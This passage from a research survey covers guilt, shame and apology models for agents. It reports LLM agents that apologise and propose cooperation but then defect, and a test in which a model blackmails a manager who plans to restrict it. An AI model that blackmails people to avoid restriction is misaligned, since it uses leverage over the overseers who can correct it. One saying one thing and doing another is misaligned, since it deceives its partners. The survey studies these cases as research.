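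After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 23% if only Claude had. It therefore seemed to treat apologising partly as something agents should do for each other. GPT-5.5 and Gemini, however, apologised for their defections regardless of what had happened before.

Claude also sometimes apologised after both agents had cooperated, but in the experiment with free apologies it did so only under the harsh penalties, where each player loses 5 even when both cooperate. It may have been responding to the bad result rather than to anything it had done wrong.

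### Who cooperated afterwards

The table below shows how often agents cooperated in the round after one of them made a free apology. It combines trials with and without information about the earlier round.

| Model | After exploiting: apologiser cooperated | After exploiting: partner cooperated | After mutual defection: apologiser cooperated | After mutual defection: partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
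| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for a defection. But they almost never defected without apologising, so there is nothing to compare these cooperation rates with. The models might have cooperated just as often if they had been unable to apologise.

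When Claude had defected, an apology was a fairly useful sign that it would cooperate. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated in 73% of the trials in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it did not. After mutual defection, the rates were 79% and 51%. But when its partner had exploited it, Claude cooperated less often after apologising (48%) than after not apologising (68%).

After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in 49% of the trials in which it apologised and 94% of those in which it did not.

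An apology can fail even when the agent honours it, because the partner may retaliate. In more than half of Gemini's trials after exploitation, the apologiser cooperated or tried to, but the agent it had exploited defected. The two had swapped roles, as tit-for-tat players do after a single defection.

### Who paid

In the experiment with compensation, an agent that apologised could take on some of its partner's penalty points. After one agent exploits the other, their penalties are 0 and 10, so a transfer of 5 would make them equal. This let Ufeoshi and colleagues test whether models would give something up when they apologised.

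No model paid after it had cooperated. After exploiting a partner, all four always apologised, but they differed in how often they paid. Each model had 30 trials:

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Payer then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
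| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini's results are the most encouraging for costly apologies. It cooperated on its next move in all 30 trials, whether or not it had paid. Its partner cooperated in all eight trials with a payment but in only four of the 22 without one, as we would expect if payment persuades a victim not to retaliate.

The experiment cannot prove that paying made the partner more cooperative. Gemini chose when to pay, so something else about those trials, such as a better-worded message, may have been the cause. Assigning payments at random would settle the question.

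Claude's results suggest the opposite. Both agents cooperated in three of the 14 trials in which Claude paid and in nine of the 16 in which it did not. Mistral paid in all 30 of its trials but then defected in 12 of them, and its partner defected in 29.

The payments may also have been too small to separate sincere agents from fakers. Under the conventional penalties, two agents that defect each get a penalty of 6. A faker that pays 3.5 and persuades its partner to cooperate can then defect for a penalty of 0, so it loses 3.5 in total instead of 6.

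Only Mistral paid after mutual defection, giving an average of 2 points across all 30 trials. Both agents can pay in this situation, and equal payments cancel out, so these payments may have had no real cost. Both agents defected again in 21 of these trials.

### When words and actions differ

Some agents proposed cooperation and then defected. In one trial, Claude apologised for exploiting its partner and suggested that both choose Option B (cooperation), but then defected. Mistral made a similar proposal in a trial that ended with both agents defecting.

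The reason an agent gave for apologizing was no more reliable. When agents that had exploited a partner gave "repairing trust" as their reason, both agents then cooperated in about 74% of Claude's trials and 23% of Mistral's. For Mistral, mutual defection was about twice as common as mutual cooperation.

In other trials, the agent did what its message proposed, but the message misdescribed the game. Claude sometimes suggested "cooperating" by both choosing Option A, which is defection and would have raised both penalties. In the compensation experiment, it apologised 13 times after it had cooperated, and all 13 trials ended with both agents defecting. At least some of these cases seem more likely to result from confusion about the options than from a plan to deceive.

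Mistral's behaviour is harder to explain this way. In the compensation experiment, it apologised in all 30 trials in which its partner had exploited it, and expressed regret and a wish to rebuild trust. It then encouraged both agents to choose Option A. It chose A itself every time, while its partner chose B in 21 of the trials. But when Mistral had exploited its partner, it encouraged Option B in 60% of its explanations. If Mistral had just confused the two labels, it should have made the same mistake in both roles.

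Ufeoshi and colleagues say this is consistent with a strategy that depends on the agent's role, but they cannot rule out inconsistency between the steps that produce the message and the move. They also decline to treat any of these mismatches as evidence of deception. Defection was Option A in every version, so a preference for the first option could also have affected the results. Swapping the labels would be a simple way to check this.

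Unlike the guilt-prone agents in the evolutionary models, a language model produces an apology and its next move in separate steps, so the apology may not predict the move.

### Imposed histories and identical partners

The agents in this experiment apologised for choices that the experimenters had made for them. Even a model that would rarely defect on its own had to respond as though it had defected. This design gives every model the same situations, but it doesn't show how often those situations would arise in real play, or whether a model would apologise more or less for a defection it had chosen itself.

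Each trial also ended after one further move, so the experiment could not measure long-term cooperation. An agent that apologised and cooperated might have defected in the next round, and an agent that retaliated might have gone on to forgive its partner.

Every model met only copies of itself, so its results depend both on how it apologises and on how it treats an agent that has exploited it. In the compensation experiment, victims of exploitation defected next at very different rates:

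| Model | Victims that defected in the next round |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 of 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59 of 60 |

GPT-5.5's apologies may have worked so well largely because its partner was another GPT-5.5, which almost never retaliated. The same apologies might have failed with Mistral as the partner. Mistral's payments might have restored cooperation with a more forgiving partner, at least in the 18 trials in which the paying model went on to cooperate. Ufeoshi and colleagues suggest pairing different models in future work.

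### Representations of guilt inside a model

Both experiments measured only what models wrote and did. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined a model's internal activity. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, including "guilty". They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, a pattern of activity that they can measure or strengthen.

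The "guilty" vector makes the model more likely to produce "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". The model's representation of guilt therefore overlaps with shame and blame, much as guilt and shame overlap in people's reports. The vector also matched the model's activity when a user wrote about forgetting their mother's birthday, though the user didn't use the word "guilty". This example shows that the model represents the concept of guilt, but because the guilt is the user's, it doesn't show that the model responds with guilt to its own offences.

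Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing. They found no evidence of a lasting pattern of activity representing the assistant's own emotional state, though the model can still infer from earlier text what that state should be. If other models work the same way, this could help explain why a written memory of guilt reduced offences in Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment, since the memory kept the relevant text in the model's input.

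Emotion vectors can also change what the model does. In one test, the model plays an office assistant that can use a secret affair to blackmail the manager who is about to restrict it. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmail him more often, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it do so less often. The test did not use the "guilty" vector, so it does not show whether guilt would have a similar effect. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that such "functional emotions" do not imply that the model feels anything.

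The same method could help answer the question the survival game left open. Researchers could measure whether the "guilty" vector becomes active when an agent reads that it feels guilty, and then suppress the vector while leaving the message in place. If the agent went back to tapping the grid, its representation of guilt would have helped restrain it. If it still held back, it would probably just be following the text. Researchers could also check whether the vector is more active when a model apologises for its own defection than when it apologises to a partner that has exploited it.

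### Guilt as a point of manipulation

An agent that changes its behaviour when told it has done wrong may do so even if the accusation is false. The News International's *AI that feels ‘guilty’?* relays a March 2026 report that researchers at Northeastern University harshly criticised AI agents until some showed apparent guilt and disabled their own functions.

In Mohammadi and Yavari's system, only an actual tap of the grid raises cortisol, so an accusation from another agent cannot change the cortisol level. But that level affects the model only through a sentence, and another agent could write a similar sentence in an ordinary message. A designer would need to make sure the agent can distinguish its own record of its actions from what others say about it.

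## Where the models agree and differ, and whether guilt is inequity aversion

A designer who chooses a model of guilt or shame also chooses which events an agent will ignore. Five situations bring out the differences, most of them based on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0:

1. Exploitation: the agent defects against a cooperator, and they get 5 and 0.
2. Luck: a random draw gives the agent 5 and another player 0. Neither had a choice, and the agent cannot share.
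3. Richer victim: the agent starts with nothing and its partner with 10. The agent exploits its partner, and they finish with 5 and 10.
4. Disappointment: the agent divides 10 equally, but its partner expected to get 8.
5. Unseen harm: the agent exploits a cooperator, but nobody else can find out what it did, including the victim.

The table shows when each model produces guilt or shame. The last row assumes that others see and condemn exploitation in every situation except the fifth.

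| Model | Exploitation | Luck | Richer victim | Disappointment | Unseen harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (being ahead) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Guilt aversion | Yes | Depends on the formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counted offences | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costly apology | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not modelled |
| Moral standard: highest total (Harsanyi) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
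| Moral standard: highest minimum (Rawls) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shame | Yes | If others suspect cheating | Yes | If others disapprove | No |

Every guilt model in the table reacts to exploitation, and a designer can make the reactions equal in size. If the cooperator expected a payoff of 3, an inequity weight (β) of 0.5, a guilt-aversion sensitivity (k) of 0.83 and a weight of 2.5 on Harsanyi's standard all reduce the value of exploitation from 5 to 2.5. All three agents then prefer the 3 they get from cooperating, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour towards cooperators which model they use. Mutual defection distinguishes some of the models, as earlier sections showed, but the other four situations distinguish them better.

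Social and non-social guilt share the row for counted offences because they differ only when the partner has also defected. The language-model agents in the survival game fit that row too, since their guilt level rises only after they themselves commit a forbidden act. Arkin's military robot fits none of the rows. Its guilt rises when it does more damage than it predicted, so if it did exactly the damage it predicted, it would incur no guilt unless its operators criticised it.

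### Ahead by luck

With a β of 0.5, an inequity-averse agent loses 2.5 for winning the draw, the same amount it loses for exploiting a cooperator. The formula contains only payoffs, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

Hughes and colleagues tested a similar case in another of their two-room button games. One agent started with twice as many apples as the other and could press a button that added apples to the other's room without reducing its own supply. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed the button significantly more often than selfish agents. The experimenters had created the inequality, so pressing the button was generous but did not make up for anything the agent had done wrong.

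For guilt aversion, the answer depends on the formula. If the draw was equally likely to give the other player 5 or 0, that player expected 2.5 but got 0. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's full formula excludes any shortfall the agent could not have prevented, so there is no guilt. The formula that Nguyen and colleagues use has no such exclusion and gives a penalty of 2.5k.

Their agents can even incur guilt for a partner's choice. In the stag hunt with rewards of 40, 30, 20 and 0, suppose the agent believes that each player is 80% likely to hunt stag, so it thinks its partner expects 31.2. If the agent hunts stag and its partner switches to hare, the partner gets 30 and the agent gets nothing. The agent also incurs guilt because its partner got 1.2 less than expected, which is a penalty of 240 at the sensitivity of 200 used in one of their experiments.

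An innocent agent can also feel shame if its shame penalty is proportional to how likely others think it is that it did wrong. If the penalty is 8 when others are certain, an agent that wins by luck loses 2.4 when they think there is a 30% chance it cheated.

### A richer victim

An aversion to being ahead produces no guilt when the agent exploits a richer partner, because the agent is still 5 behind afterwards. Envy makes exploitation more attractive, because cooperating would leave the agent with 3 and its partner with 13, a gap of 10. With an envy weight (α) of 0.5, the agent's gain from exploiting rises from 2 to 4.5.

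This result assumes that the agent compares everything the two players own. If it compares only the latest round, it is 5 ahead and incurs guilt as usual. The running sum that Hughes and colleagues use falls between the two because it gives older rewards less weight. If rewards lose 10% of their weight at each step, 10 apples that the partner ate 20 steps ago count for only 1.2. The agent would then appear to be ahead and would incur guilt. Whether the agent is penalised for robbing a rich partner therefore depends on how recently the partner became rich.

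Rawls's standard favours exploiting the partner because doing so raises the lowest payoff from 3 to 5. The agent would incur guilt of 2 for cooperating and none for exploiting. Under Harsanyi's standard, exploiting the partner produces guilt of 1 because it lowers the total payoff from 16 to 15. Some people would call the act theft and others redistribution, and a designer who chooses one of these standards takes a side in that disagreement.

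### A disappointed partner

In the fourth situation, the partner gets 5 after expecting 8, so guilt aversion produces a penalty of 3k, the same as for exploiting a cooperator who expected 3. If k is above 1, the agent does better by giving the partner the full 8, since each extra unit lowers its payoff by 1 but its guilt by k.

None of the other guilt models produces guilt here, because the two payoffs are equal, the total is 10 however the agent divides it, no division could raise the lowest payoff above 5, and nobody has committed an offence.

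But a partner can also suffer a real loss when payoffs are equal. In Mehta and Shah's lottery game, suppose a decider rejects a safe 10 for each player and picks a lottery that pays each of them 30 or 0. If both lose, their payoffs are equal, so inequity aversion produces no penalty. With the weight of 1.118, Mehta and Shah's formula deducts about 16.8 before scaling, because the partner's payoff is 15 below the lottery's average. It deducts the same amount if only the partner loses.

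### Harm that nobody sees

Without an audience, the shame penalty is zero, while most of the guilt penalties stay the same. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues open *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt* with a passage from an Alice Munro story about how bad a wrongdoer will feel even if nobody ever knows. Their counter likewise records offences whether or not anyone discovers them. But they also suggest that guilt evolved as a fear that others would detect the harm, which is closer to shame as defined here.

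They also quote Kant's view that, in ethics, a person is guilty for merely thinking of violating someone's rights. Their agents incur no guilt for such thoughts, because the guilt counter rises only after a defection.

In the model of costly apology, partners always see each other's moves, so no harm goes unseen. If one did, an apology would reveal it, and the offender would give up some of its payoff to win back cooperation it had never lost. An agent whose guilt worked only through its effect on partners would therefore have no reason to confess.

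Inequity aversion and guilt aversion both require the other player's payoff, so they fail when the agent has no information about the harm it has done. A counter of the agent's own defections still works, because it requires only the agent's own moves.

### The case for treating guilt as inequity aversion

Inequity aversion requires less information than most of the other models, because the agent has to know what everyone received but not what they expected or which acts were wrong.

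Researchers can also estimate the weights from people's choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Fehr and Schmidt predict that a proposer with a β above 0.5 will offer half. They suggest estimating each person's weights in one experiment and using them to predict that person's behaviour in another. Guilt aversion is harder to test because it depends on beliefs about other people's beliefs.

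The name is also well established. Hashidate (September 2026) labels the two weights "envy" and "guilt", and models of trust games use the second label in the same way. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) models a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee. In each round, the investor receives 20 and can send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return.

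They use the inequity-aversion formula without its envy term, call β the player's "guilt" parameter and give it three possible values: 0, 0.4 and 1. Their players choose with some randomness, favouring options with higher utility. The table shows a trustee who has received 60 and considers only the current round:

| Guilt parameter | Utility of keeping all 60 | Utility of returning 30 | More likely choice of the two |
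|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | Keeping, by about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 30 | Keeping, by about 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | Returning, by about 22,000 to 1 |

Players also use the parameter to predict each other. An investor starts by treating the three values as equally likely, then revises those probabilities after seeing what the trustee returns.

Hula and colleagues adopted the formula partly because many human trustees return an even split in the last round, when returning money can no longer benefit them. They call the formula a convenient choice and don't claim it is the only explanation. In this game, a trustee gets ahead mainly by keeping money that someone entrusted to it, so the size of its lead is a good measure of its betrayal.

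Fehr and Schmidt's account allows this use. They write that their model "is silent as to why" the weights are positive, and that the weights can represent "a direct concern for equality as well as a reduced form concern for intentions". "Reduced form" means that a weight can capture the effect of intentions without the model representing them. The justification is that people usually judge an intention by whether the act leads to a fair result. Under this interpretation, β could stand for guilt when players earn more than others by treating them unfairly.

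### The case against

The same parameter in the trust game also penalises an investor who sends nothing. That investor has 20 and the trustee has 0, so a guilt parameter of 0.4 reduces the investor's utility to 12, although the investor has betrayed nobody. The parameter need not be called guilt. *Classification of investors*, a figure from an earlier ten-round trust study with 195 pairs, sorts investors by "inequality aversion".

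The weights people put on inequality also depend on who caused it. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an ultimatum game experiment in which offers came from either a proposer or a random device. Some people rejected unequal offers in both cases, but they demanded more when a person had chosen the offer. In the model, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 20% when α is 1/3 and 30% when α is 0.75. Someone whose minimum rose from 20% to 30% would therefore need an α more than twice as high for the same division of money.

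That experiment concerns envy, but Gädeke and colleagues describe a similar result for guilt. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants made errors that caused a partner pain, then divided money with that partner. Guilt made them more averse to being ahead and less averse to being behind. This connects guilt with inequity aversion but also suggests that the two differ. If causing harm changes how much people weigh being ahead or behind, a model with fixed weights leaves out part of what guilt does. The Beijing experiment, *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, likewise found that guilt rose with both responsibility and harm.

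Another objection is that inequity aversion does not lead an agent to make amends to its victim in particular. Suppose an agent has exploited one player and has 5, while the victim and a bystander both have 0. Giving 1 to the bystander reduces the agent's penalty as much as giving 1 to the victim.

Inequity aversion can also make agents destroy value. Envy makes a responder with an α of 0.75 reject an offer of 25%, which leaves both players with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1 to rule out similar waste from an aversion to being ahead.

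Because the learning version repeats the penalty at every step, it can have the same effect even with a small β. In the earlier example, a β of 0.05 cancelled the value of an apple. With a β of 0.1, the penalty would be twice the apple's value, so the agent would do better not to eat it, even if nobody else could reach it. This may be why Mohamed and colleagues' agents stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong.

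Destroying value is not unique to inequity aversion, though. The reformers of Pereira and colleagues also give up some payoff without benefiting their victims.

Of the researchers who model guilt in other ways, Nguyen and colleagues most explicitly reject treating it as inequity aversion. They call guilt aversion and inequity aversion "conceptually different" because a guilt-averse agent has to estimate what its partner believes about it, while an inequity-averse agent does not. The agents do need to know different things, but this does not make guilt aversion a better account of blame. As shown above, Nguyen and colleagues' own formula can penalise an agent for its partner's choice. They also blur the distinction by describing the added reward as a motivation to be fair to others.

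Pereira and colleagues define guilt as "arising from actual harm done to others from inappropriate action or inaction". This rules out equating it with inequity aversion, because being lucky or ahead of others is not enough to cause guilt. Mehta and Shah list inequity aversion as a separate kind of social signal but do not argue against identifying it with guilt. Hughes and colleagues, who use inequity aversion, say only that its two penalties may "colloquially" be thought of as "reductionist models" of envy and guilt.

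The objections to equating guilt with inequity aversion are stronger than the case for it. Inequity aversion is a reasonable substitute for guilt when players start out equal and get ahead mainly by wronging one another, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Elsewhere, it can penalise innocent agents and fail to penalise harmful ones. A designer could avoid penalising luck by applying the penalty only to leads that the agent caused. But an agent that robs a richer one and remains poorer has no lead to penalise, so a more general model of guilt has to base the penalty on the harm.

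### Three effects of guilt

Inequity aversion is an answer to the question of what triggers guilt. What guilt then does is a separate choice, and the same trigger can have different effects. Suppose an agent exploits a cooperator for 5 and incurs guilt of 2.5:

| Type of guilt | Agent's score in the game | Effect of the guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in learning | 5 | The agent learns from a reward of 2.5. Cooperating would have brought 3, so it learns to cooperate. |
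| Payoff cost in evolution | 2.5 | When the agent compares itself with a guiltless exploiter that scored 5, it copies that strategy about 92% of the time. |
| Costly signal | 2.5 | If the signal restores mutual cooperation, the agent gains 2 per round and recovers the cost in the second round. |

Pereira and colleagues use this distinction to separate their work from two other models. In the model of Gaudou and colleagues, guilt enters the utility that an agent uses to make decisions, whereas in Pereira's model it reduces the payoff that determines whether other agents copy the agent's strategy. Pereira and colleagues also note that Rosenstock and O'Connor model behaviour associated with guilt, such as apology, but not a loss from experiencing guilt.

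An operator who kept only the highest-scoring agents would still tend to remove those with a learning penalty. A guilty learner that has learned to cooperate earns 3 from each cooperator, while a guiltless learner that defects earns 5.

A signal works only if partners can recognise it, for instance by the frowns and avoided eye contact that Pereira and colleagues mention as signs of guilt in people.

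A result about one effect may therefore not apply to another. For example, non-social guilt disappeared from Pereira's well-mixed populations because unrepentant defectors earned more. That result does not rule out building such guilt into learning agents if the designer chooses to keep the guilty agents despite their lower scores.
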